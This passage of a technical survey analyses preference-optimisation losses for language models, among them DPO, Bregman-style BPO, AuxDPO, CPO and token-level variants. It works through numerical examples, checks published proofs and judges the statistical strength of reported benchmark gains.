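A preference pair with a high CHES score is likely to lower the probability of the preferred response. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests instead reduced its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a supervised term on the preferred responses.

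Filtering by this score may not preserve the optimum, because the score depends on which response won. It includes $\|H_w\|^2$ but not the squared norm for the losing response. The sums also grow with length, so a pair tends to score higher when the shorter response won. A filter may then remove the pair when the shorter response won but keep it when the longer one won, which breaks the condition that inclusion in the dataset must not depend on the winner. Computing the score in both orders and removing the pair if either score is high would avoid this.

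A preferred response's probability can fall even under the optimal policy. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy in the three-response example gives B a probability of 0.245, down from 0.3 in the reference, although people prefer B to A. The lost probability goes to C, which people prefer to B. When logs show the probabilities of preferred responses falling, one should therefore check what the model now generates instead.

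### Suppressing the loser and keeping the winner

Whether the preferred response falls at a given step depends on the gradients of both responses. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out the condition. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the parameters, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the strengths with which the loss pushes the winner up and the loser down. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

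$$d_w\|s_w\|^2-d_l\langle s_w,s_l\rangle\quad\text{(winner)},\qquad d_w\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-d_l\|s_l\|^2\quad\text{(loser)}.$$

The gradients of two responses to one prompt usually point in similar directions, so lowering the loser's probability usually lowers the winner's too. Suppose the loser's gradient $s_l$ is 1.5 times as long as the winner's gradient $s_w$, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. If $d_w=d_l$, the winner changes by $1-1.2=-0.2$ units and the loser by $1.2-2.25=-1.05$, so the margin grows even though both responses become less likely.

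The ratio $d_w/d_l$ must lie within a certain range, here between 1.2 and 1.875, for the winner not to fall and the loser not to rise. Chen and colleagues call this range the *disentanglement band*. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise.

They list several losses from density-ratio estimation among those that treat the winner and loser separately, but they are wrong to include BPO. Its loss depends only on the margin, so $d_w=d_l=\beta\,w(u)$, exactly as in DPO. In the example, every generator lowers the winner's probability, because the weight multiplies both changes without affecting their signs. The generator can still influence displacement by changing how far training moves each margin, and a positive $\lambda$ gives the most weight to pairs that are already well separated.

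Their remedy, *reward calibration*, rescales the two parts of the gradient so that $d_w/d_l$ equals $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale. In the example, this ratio is 1.5, and the changes become +0.24 for the winner and −0.37 for the loser. To save time, they estimate the gradient lengths from the last layers only. Training Mistral-7B then takes 11.4 hours instead of 11.

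Calibration does not move DPO's optimum if it uses the exact gradient lengths for each pair. The factor applied to a response then depends on the two gradient lengths and not on which response won, so the gradients from majority and minority labels still cancel at the correct log-odds. However, the practical version smooths the ratio of gradient lengths with a moving average over training steps, which makes the factor depend on whether the response won or lost. If losing responses have longer gradients on average, the gradients no longer cancel, and the remainder pushes up the probability of both responses, much like a supervised term.

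Calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4 on Mistral-7B, but only from 44.8 to 45.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The Mistral baseline looks odd, however. Its scores on three benchmarks are identical to those of another run that scored zero in mathematics, and two of those three are close to chance, yet its own mathematics scores are normal. The small gain on Qwen is probably a better guide to how much calibration helps a DPO run that was already working.

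### Models that cannot represent the reward

Even with unlimited labels for every pair, a network may be unable to reach all the required margins at once. DPO then settles for the closest reward the network can express, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that the distance it minimises is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{true win rate}\,\|\,\text{model win rate}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons of each pair. The counts therefore determine which pairs it fits well.

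Their example has three responses, here called D, E and F, with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform reference policy. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising D's probability therefore always lowers E's, and the model can represent only implicit rewards that are multiples of (1, −1, 0).

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. People prefer D, so DPO raises $\theta$ until the margin of D over F is correct. That lowers E, the best response. The table gives the results at $\beta=1$.

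| Training | $\theta$ | Policy (D, E, F) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons D against F | 1.00 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 0.205, 0.481, 0.314 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.091, 0.664, 0.245 | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than the reference, even with unlimited correct labels and perfect optimisation. RLHF with the true reward cannot do this, because it can always keep the reference, and it prefers another policy only if the added reward at least offsets the divergence penalty. Changing the generator would not help DPO here, because every BPO loss fits the dominant pair in the same way.

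Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable offset $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward. The offsets absorb the part of the reward that the network cannot represent. Without a restriction they could explain all the labels and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

To first order, offsets that satisfy this have no effect on the RLHF solution. In the example, the condition requires D and E to have equal offsets. The true rewards then split in only one way, as

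$$(1,2,0)=-0.5\,(1,-1,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0),$$

so $\theta=-0.5$ at $\beta=1$, however unequal the counts, as long as the data contains all three comparisons. The average reward is 1.20. The move is in the right direction but only about half as large as RLHF's, because the theory holds for small departures from the reference. At larger $\beta$ the two solutions come together.

The practical version of AuxDPO gives each recorded response one offset and replaces the condition on the offsets with a penalty estimated from the dataset. A large network has more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of those responses may well be linearly independent. In that case only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly, and AuxDPO differs from DPO only because the soft penalty allows nonzero offsets.

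AuxDPO still did well in tests. Llama-3.1-8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When the model was trained on part of MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. These results support the method but do not show that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores.

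### How the generator changes the compromise

In the example with D, E and F, one pair dominated and all generators gave the same result. When no single pair dominates, the result depends on the generator. Consider two equally common pairs with true win rates of 0.6 and 0.9, and a one-parameter model that can only produce a margin of $a$ for the first and $2a$ for the second. The correct margins are 0.405 and 2.197. No value of $a$ fits both, because the second margin is 5.4 times the first.

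For DPO, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$\big(\sigma(a)-0.6\big)+2\big(\sigma(2a)-0.9\big)=0,$$

which holds at $a=0.86$. For a general weight $w$ the condition is

$$0.6\,w(a)-0.4\,w(-a)+2\,\big[0.9\,w(2a)-0.1\,w(-2a)\big]=0.$$

| Loss | $a$ | Fitted win rate (true 0.6) | Fitted win rate (true 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| DPO | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
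| SBA, $\lambda=-\tfrac12$ | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| KLIEP ($\lambda=0$) | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| SBA, $\lambda=1$ | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Every loss overstates the weak preference and understates the strong one. As $\lambda$ rises, the fit to the strong preference improves and the fit to the weak one worsens, because a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to pairs with large margins. The SBA scale $s$ does not affect $a$, because it only multiplies the loss by a constant.

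If the second win rate were 0.692 instead of 0.9, the correct margins would be 0.405 and 0.811, the model could fit both, and every row would give $a=0.405$. Kim and colleagues prove their theorem for this case. When the model cannot fit all the pairs, choosing a generator also means choosing which errors to accept, and which choice gives the better language model can't be predicted from theory alone.

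### Must the optimal policy already rank the preferred response higher?

Yang and colleagues propose another condition for the guarantee. In Theorem 3.5, they claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than its rejected partner. The three-response example violates this condition at $\beta=2$, where the optimal policy gives A a higher probability than C although people prefer C. Yet the DPO loss still has the same optimum as RLHF there, as shown in the derivation of DPO, so the theorem's proof must contain an error.

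To prove that the condition is necessary, Yang and colleagues start from an optimal policy that violates it and slightly raise the preferred response's log-ratio relative to the rejected one's. This lowers the loss on the recorded label, so they conclude that the optimal policy cannot be DPO's minimum. But their argument counts only one label for the pair. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, A wins in a fifth of them, and the loss on those labels rises.

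At the optimum, the margin of C over A is $\ln4$. Raising it by 0.2 changes the loss as follows:

| | Margin $\ln 4$ | Margin $\ln 4+0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels naming C (80%) | 0.2231 | 0.1862 |
| Labels naming A (20%) | 1.6094 | 1.7725 |
| Average | 0.5004 | 0.5035 |

The average rises, so the optimal policy is still the minimum.

If every pair instead has one fixed label, the step in the proof is valid. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the optimal policy does not minimise it. But this is equally true when the condition holds, because the argument does not depend on how the optimal policy ranks the two responses. At $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives C probability 0.421 and A 0.263, in line with what people prefer, yet a dataset with only the label C over A would still push the margin past $\ln4$.

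| Labels | Optimal policy ranks the pair as people do | Optimal policy ranks it the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from Bradley-Terry, unlimited | DPO's minimiser is $\pi^*$ | DPO's minimiser is $\pi^*$ |
| One fixed label per pair | not $\pi^*$ | not $\pi^*$ |

The labels are therefore what matters. The theorem appears to hold because the proof that the condition is sufficient assumes Bradley-Terry win rates, while the proof that it is necessary assumes a single label.

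Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the preference pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This figure is weak evidence about whether DPO works, because it is based on the probabilities of whole responses, and a long response is usually less probable than a short one, regardless of quality. The reward differences used to calculate it also look too small. They average 0.20 after division by $\beta$, so 0.02 before it, which would correspond to a win rate of 50.5% under Bradley-Terry. The reward scores were probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale.

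The alternative loss, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a term from the margin before applying the logistic loss. The term is a constant $\gamma$ times the sum of the reciprocals of the two responses' probabilities under the reference policy. Swapping the winner and loser leaves the term unchanged, so the ratio does not invert and CPO, as intended, has a different optimum from DPO. Taken literally, the formula is unusable for long responses. If a response has a log-probability of −400, the term exceeds $10^{170}$ at the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.25$, so a working implementation must put these probabilities on some other scale.

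CPO may still be useful when the reference policy is bad. Yang and colleagues deliberately made a bad reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the data, then trained on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent, CPO had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference even when the reference is bad, so an objective with a different optimum can be the better choice in that case.

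## What the experiments show

Theory cannot determine which generator gives the better language model, so the case for replacing DPO with another BPO loss depends on experiments. Kim and colleagues compared the losses on dialogue, summarisation and two public chat benchmarks. In 2026 a second team tested BPO on questions with known answers.

### Dialogue and summarisation

The dialogue experiment follows the original DPO setup. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, then trained copies of that model with different losses but the same β, learning rate and batch size. On 100 randomly chosen test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's response with the dataset's preferred response. It judged each pair in both orders, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first.

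Two other metrics measure variety, which preference training tends to reduce. *Predictive entropy* uses the token probabilities of five sampled responses per prompt, and higher values mean more variety. *Self-BLEU* measures how much those five responses overlap, so lower values are better.

| Loss | Wins against preferred response (%) | Wins against SFT model (%) | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
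| None (SFT model) | 33.5 | – | 3.508 | 0.096 |
| DPO | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.801 | 0.145 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 34.5 | 55.5 | 3.354 | 0.088 |
| f-DPO, χ² | 53.5 | 72.0 | 2.369 | 0.134 |
| f-PO, Jensen-Shannon | 54.5 | 76.0 | 2.531 | 0.154 |
| KLIEP | 48.5 | 71.5 | 2.901 | 0.151 |
| LSIF | 50.5 | 72.5 | 2.908 | 0.139 |
| SBA, λ = 1.2 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 3.010 | 0.132 |

f-DPO and f-PO trade wins for variety. With forward KL, f-DPO keeps most of the original entropy but wins hardly more often than the SFT model. With χ² it wins more often than DPO and loses entropy. All four versions of f-PO that Kim and colleagues tried beat DPO against the preferred responses, and all four had lower entropy. SBA improved on DPO in both respects. Since f-DPO and the simplified f-PO mostly aim at other policies, only the comparisons among BPO losses hold the target fixed.

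The summarisation experiments used GPT-J, trained on 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. At a sampling temperature of 0.25, DPO won 47.0% of comparisons with the preferred summaries and SBA won 61.0%. Entropy was also higher with SBA, at 0.318 compared with 0.276 for DPO. SBA had the higher win rate at every temperature tested.

Length may account for part of this gain, because these win rates do not correct for it. In one published example, a man asks whether police need a warrant to enter his home on a welfare call. DPO's summary leaves out the question. SBA's summary is longer and includes it, and GPT-4 rates it above the dataset's summary because it is "more detailed". SBA's summary is also longer than DPO's in the other published example, and GPT-4 again cites its detail.

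DPO may also have been a weak baseline here. Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model, also based on GPT-J, won about 61% of its comparisons, although those were against human-written summaries and the model sampled at temperature zero.

### How much could be chance

A win rate near one half has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$ when it comes from $n$ independent judgements. Kim and colleagues collected two GPT-4 judgements for each of 100 prompts. If the two judgements of a prompt always agreed, $n$ would be 100 and the error 5.0 points. If they were independent, $n$ would be 200 and the error 3.5 points. The true error lies between these two values.

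The difference between two such win rates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 5.0 to 7.1 points. SBA's lead over DPO in dialogue is 8.5 points, which is 1.2 to 1.7 standard errors and could easily be chance. Its lead in summarisation is 14 points, or 2.0 to 2.8 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. If both models answered the same prompts, the standard error would be somewhat smaller, because an easy prompt helps both. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.5 points at the usual 5% significance level would require about 540 prompts in the worst case.

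These figures cover only the choice of prompts. Training the same model again with a different random seed would add further variation.

### The sweep over λ

The 57.0% for SBA is the best result from eight values of λ. The table also shows BA, the unscaled version of the same loss. The last column gives the ratio of BA's pair weight to SBA's at the start of training, which is $4(1+\lambda)$.

| λ | BA: wins (%) | SBA: wins (%) | Scale of BA relative to SBA |
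|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 51.0 | not run | 0.4 |
| −0.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 48.5 | 53.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 8 |
| 1.2 | failed | 57.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | failed | 53.5 | 10 |
| 2 | failed | 47.0 | 12 |
| 3 | failed | 46.0 | 16 |

The highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true win rate of the setting that produced it. The eight SBA scores average 51.75%. If that were the true win rate for every value of λ, and the scores had independent errors of 3.5 to 5 points, the highest would average 57 to 59%. The observed high of 57.0% is therefore about what chance alone would produce. But the scores rise and then fall fairly smoothly as λ grows, which random errors would rarely do, and Kim and colleagues report that entropy also improved up to a point. λ probably has some real effect, though smaller than the headline gain.

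In this comparison, Kim and colleagues tested DPO at one setting and SBA at eight. They do not describe a separate set of prompts for choosing λ.

In the rows at λ = −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, BA and SBA are the same loss multiplied by different constants, so any difference between their scores must come from scale or from chance. SBA averages 3 points more than BA over these four rows. At λ = 0, where BA is KLIEP, BA scored 48.5% and SBA scored 53.5%.

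*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) studies a closely related effect of scale. DPO's gradient contains a factor of β, so under plain gradient descent a smaller β also means smaller steps. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. As a result, at a fixed learning rate, the final distance from the reference policy rose and then fell as β grew. The policy barely moved at β = 0.0005, while the KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. Adaptive optimisers hide most of this effect except at very small β. Kim and colleagues used the adaptive optimiser RMSprop, so a constant factor should have mostly cancelled.

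Either explanation weakens the case that the generator's shape produced the 8.5-point lead. If a change of scale can add 5 points, changing the learning rate might do the same for DPO. If the 5 points are noise, the 8.5-point lead is not much larger than the noise.

A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each loss. Kim and colleagues observed that the margins spread out more as λ increases, and suggested this may explain the better scores. DPO could also reach wider margins with a higher learning rate or a second pass over the data, but Kim and colleagues did not report such a run. Tang and colleagues found that their GPO losses performed about equally well once each had its own β, which suggests tuning would narrow the gap.

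Kim and colleagues attribute BA's failures to very large gradients, but this may not fully explain them. At the clipping floor of $R=0.01$, the formulas give a pair weight of about 550 for BA at λ = 1.2 and 250,000 for SBA at λ = 3, yet the SBA run finished. The difference may come from the start of training, when every pair has $R=1$ and the weight is 4.4 for BA and 0.5 for SBA.

Another experiment combined SBA with f-DPO, whose target also stays the same when the generator changes. With the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the logistic loss had a win rate of 52.0%, while SBA had 54.5% at λ = −0.5, 55.0% at both λ = 0 and λ = 0.5, and 48.5% at λ = 1. With forward KL, the logistic loss had a win rate of 34.5%, and SBA's was higher at two of the same four λ values. Setting λ = 1 gave the worst SBA result with both divergences, although it was nearly the best choice with the ordinary ratio, so a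 λ tuned for one model ratio may not suit another.

### What changed in the summarisation run

The larger gain was in summarisation, with λ = −0.5. This is surprising because this setting weights pairs much as DPO does early in training, and in dialogue it scored 48.0%, half a percentage point below DPO.

The summarisation run also used a tighter clip than the dialogue runs, which may have acted as early stopping for pairs the model had already learned. Running DPO with the same clip would separate the effect of clipping from that of the generator, and would take one extra line of code. Until someone does this, the 14 points can be attributed only to λ = −0.5 and clipping together, on one task and 100 prompts.

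### Chat benchmarks

The two external benchmarks use more prompts and a fixed opponent. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both the opponent and the judge. Its *length-controlled* win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, with an older GPT-4 as the opponent and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. All BPO runs used λ = −0.5 and clipping.

| Model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
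|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, BPO with SimPO's ratio | 55.9 | 51.5 | 38.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 21.4 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, BPO with SimPO's ratio | 23.7 | 20.9 | 16.9 |

The 55.9% was the highest length-controlled score for any model built on Llama-3-8B, as far as Kim and colleagues knew. It provides little evidence about ratio matching as the theorem defines it, because SimPO's ratio does not invert when the two responses are swapped and the optimality guarantee does not carry over.

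BPO's practical gain over SimPO is modest. Its raw win rate on Llama has a standard error of 1.5 points. If SimPO's is similar, BPO's 4-point lead is about 1.9 standard errors of the difference, or somewhat more after accounting for the shared prompts. BPO's answers were about 6% longer than SimPO's, and correcting for length reduces the lead to 2.2 points. On Arena-Hard, BPO's 95% confidence interval is 35.5% to 39.7%, which includes SimPO's 36.5%.

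On Mistral the raw scores are practically equal. BPO's answers were 7% shorter there, and its lead appears only after the correction for length.

The only external result for the ordinary DPO ratio comes from Mistral-7B, where BPO raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 15.1% to 19.1%. If each score has an error of roughly 1 point, as the raw win rates of the weaker Mistral models do, the 4-point gain is nearly three times the error of the difference, which makes it better supported than the dialogue result. However, Kim and colleagues took the DPO score from the SimPO paper and trained only the BPO model themselves, so the gap may reflect differences in training settings as well as the change of loss and the clipping.

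### Scores from another team

*TokenRatio* introduces a token-level version of BPO and includes the original BPO with the SBA loss as a baseline. It starts from public SFT models based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, trains them on versions of UltraFeedback, and tests them on six benchmarks. These cover common sense (HellaSwag, Winogrande), science questions (ARC), general knowledge (MMLU), resistance to popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

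| Test | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, BPO | Llama, DPO | Llama, BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 82.39 | 81.03 | 81.23 | 81.68 |
| ARC | 59.40 | 57.67 | 56.05 | 54.95 |
| MMLU | 59.15 | 59.16 | 61.70 | 61.48 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.30 | 41.71 | 48.47 | 47.88 |
| Winogrande | 77.74 | 77.26 | 75.84 | 75.13 |
| GSM8K | 34.87 | 32.90 | 74.20 | 73.22 |
| Average | 59.30 | 58.29 | 66.24 | 65.72 |

DPO scores higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, but mostly by very little. If the published standard errors are combined as if the models had answered different questions, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 0.6 to 0.7 points. DPO's lead is then about 1.6 standard errors on Mistral and 0.8 on Llama. The models answered the same questions, so the true standard errors are probably smaller. Both losses clearly improved on the SFT models, which averaged 55.59 and 63.82.

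These results are consistent with the win rates. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a judge chose between free-form answers, which is the kind of choice that UltraFeedback and the other preference datasets train a model for. Most of the six benchmarks test whether the model picks or produces a correct answer. A model can get better at writing answers that a judge prefers while giving correct answers no more often than before, or slightly less often. The DPO stage of Instella-MoE was an extreme case, in which training converged while benchmark scores fell.

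The two teams also trained different models. *TokenRatio* reports that no code was available, so its team reimplemented BPO with the published hyperparameters. The conference record for Kim and colleagues lists a code repository, so a later replication could use the original code. The published Llama 3 settings are for SimPO's ratio, so it is unclear which settings *TokenRatio* used with the ordinary ratio. If its BPO runs used λ = −0.5, one would expect scores close to DPO's, because the weights are so similar.

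The diversity results agree less well. On 100 UltraFeedback prompts, *TokenRatio* reports that BPO, like DPO, has low entropy and much overlap between samples. Kim and colleagues found a large entropy gain in dialogue, but at λ = 1.2, so the choice of λ may again explain the disagreement.

*BPO* (2025) describes an unrelated method with the same abbreviation, built on a "balanced reward margin". On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that method averaged 46.7 over five tests, compared with 41.0 for DPO, but its scores are not evidence about Bregman losses.

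### Other losses and other model sizes

The broadest recent comparison of preference losses shows how hard it is to establish gains over DPO, though it does not include a new BPO loss. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO and 19 alternatives, including IPO, the hinge loss and EXO. Li ran each loss with five seeds and trained the models on their own answers to GSM8K problems. DPO averaged 49.8% on the GSM8K test. None of the alternatives was significantly better after correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

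This is weaker evidence against small gains than it sounds, because DPO's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A loss with similar variation would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass the corrected test, and ORPO, with a lead of 4.1, did not pass. The same variation also weakens any claim based on one training run per loss. Separately, Li found a bug in how the training code passed seeds to the data sampler, which made runs with different seeds identical. Error bars from such runs would be zero and would not measure the variation between seeds.

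Li's results also support the idea that preference losses differ mostly on the task used for training. GSM8K scores varied by 19.3 points across five methods, from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The trained models' scores varied by only 0.47 points on three general benchmarks, none of which tested mathematics.

Results may not carry over between model sizes either. SimPO scored lowest of the five main offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%, against 49.1% for DPO) and highest at 7 billion (85.8%, against 83.9% for DPO). The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Li argues that model size, rather than LoRA, caused the reversal, because LoRA made almost no difference at 3 billion parameters.

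Published tests of BPO as an ordinary preference loss cover only models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues' results for positive λ, the setting that departs most from DPO, all come from one 2.8-billion-parameter model and one dialogue dataset. These losses remain untested on larger models and on mixture-of-experts models such as Instella-MoE.

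## Matching ratios token by token

DPO and the BPO losses compare whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time. A label doesn't show which of several hundred tokens decided the comparison, so DPO raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred response and lowers that of every token in the rejected one, all with the same weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. If a rejected solution contains one mistake, DPO lowers the log-probability of the correct steps with the same weight as the mistake. *TokenRatio* tries to fix this with Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which matches a ratio at each token position.

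### The value of a prefix

A *prefix* $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. Suppose the reward arrives only when the response is complete. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the average final reward if the reference policy generates everything after $s$. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the average final reward if the next token is $a$ and the reference policy generates the rest. The *advantage* $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better $a$ is than the reference policy's average choice.

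In the three-response example, let A be "No.", B be "Yes." and C be "Yes!", with two tokens each. Under the reference policy, the first token is "No" or "Yes" with probability 0.5 each. After "No", the next token is always a full stop. After "Yes", it is a full stop with probability 0.6 and an exclamation mark with probability 0.4. A, B and C therefore have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before. The action value of "Yes" is $0.6\ln2+0.4\ln4=0.970$ and that of "No" is 0. The state value of the prompt is 0.485, so the advantage of "Yes" is 0.485 and that of "No" is −0.485.

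### DPO's optimum is already right for every token

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive DPO again with tokens as the actions. Define the *soft value* of a prefix as

$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big].$$

The RLHF-optimal policy then satisfies, for each token $a$,

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}=V^*(s,a)-V^*(s),$$

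where $(s,a)$ is the prefix extended by $a$. Adding this up over a response, all the intermediate soft values cancel and leave $r-V^*(x)$. The two responses in a pair share the prompt, so $V^*(x)$ cancels as well, and the result is the ordinary DPO margin.

At $\beta=1$ the soft values are 0.642 for the prompt, 1.030 after "Yes" and 1.386 after "Yes!". The optimal probability of "Yes" is therefore $0.5\,e^{0.388}=0.737$, and the optimal probability of "!" after "Yes" is $0.4\,e^{0.357}=0.571$. Their product is 0.421, the probability that the optimal policy gives C. A policy that minimises the DPO loss exactly gets every next-token probability right without token-level labels, so the case for a token-level loss must rest on how well it learns from limited data.

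### The token-level objective has a different optimum

TBPO takes its objective from Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO). At each prefix, the next-token distribution should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[A(s,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

This has the same form as the RLHF problem, with a token in place of a response, so the solution does too:

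$$\pi^+(z|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|s)\,e^{Q(s,z)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{Q(s,z)/\beta}\big].$$

Using $Q$ or $A$ makes no difference here, because $V(s)$ is the same for every next token.

In the example, $\pi^+$ gives "Yes" a probability of 0.725, while the RLHF optimum gives it 0.737. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore (0.275, 0.311, 0.414) under $\pi^+$ and (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) under the RLHF optimum. The two policies differ because $Q$ is calculated as if the reference policy will write the rest of the response, whereas the RLHF optimum is calculated with the improved policy writing it.

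That gap is small, but it can be large in other cases. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. On the right, the reference policy earns 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward there is 0.05. If the reference policy chooses each branch half the time and $\beta=0.1$, $\pi^+$ goes left with probability 0.62 and earns 0.44 on average. The RLHF optimum almost always goes right and chooses the continuation that earns 1, so its average reward is 0.997.

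The same paper compares the two targets by steering a fixed model's token choices with learned values. On GSM8K, with Llama 3 8B, the token-level rule reached 77.8% accuracy at a KL divergence of 6.39, and the rule based on soft values reached 78.4% at 2.65. The training methods differed in other ways, so the targets may not explain the whole gap.

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, gives the condition for the two to agree: the normalisers accumulated along a response must be the same for every response to the prompt. This is not true in general. *TokenRatio* proves that TBPO preserves the optimal policy, but the policy it refers to is $\pi^+$. Since $\pi^+$ generally differs from $\pi^*$, TBPO does not preserve $\pi^*$ in general.

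### TDPO and TIS-DPO: one label spread over many tokens

Solving the formula for $\pi^+$ for the action value gives

$$Q(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^+(z|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|s)}+\beta\log Z(s).$$

In DPO the normaliser depends only on the prompt and cancels. Here it depends on the prefix, and after the first token the two responses usually have different prefixes. TDPO gets round this with advantages. Averaging the equation over the reference policy gives $V(s)$, and subtracting that average removes $Z(s)$:

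$$A(s,z)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^+(z|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|s)}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^+(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The advantages along a response add up to its reward minus $V(x)$, so the Bradley-Terry model for whole responses becomes $\sigma(u-\delta)$. Here $u$ is DPO's margin, and $\delta$ is $\beta$ times the summed KL divergence along the rejected response minus $\beta$ times the sum along the preferred one. For C against A, $\pi^+$ has $u=1.327$ and $\delta=-0.059$, so $u-\delta$ is $\ln4$, the correct value.

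Zeng and colleagues then halve $\delta$ in their preferred version, TDPO₂, and stop the gradient through the preferred response's divergence. This moves the optimum again, because at the correct log-odds the gradients on $u$ from majority and minority labels cancel, but each label also contributes a gradient that moves its rejected response back towards the reference, and those gradients add up.

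On the Helpful and Harmless data, TDPO₂ scored 67.3% on the TDPO paper's accuracy measure, compared with 59.4% for DPO, and had an entropy of 4.92, compared with 3.20. *TGDPO* (2025) ran TDPO as a baseline on three chat benchmarks and found that it performed very similarly to DPO.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, keep TDPO's loss and give each token its own weight. They estimate a token's reward as the log ratio of the probabilities it gets from two models, one that favours good responses and one that favours bad ones. The weight rises with this estimate in a preferred response and falls with it in a rejected one. Of the three ways they tried to make the two models, running DPO twice, once with the labels reversed, worked best.

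These weights depend on which response won. If the same response fills both positions, its tokens get different weights in each, so the ratio usually isn't 1, and swapping the pair doesn't invert it. TIS-DPO may still direct training to the right tokens, but it isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum of either objective.

### A Bradley-Terry model for next tokens

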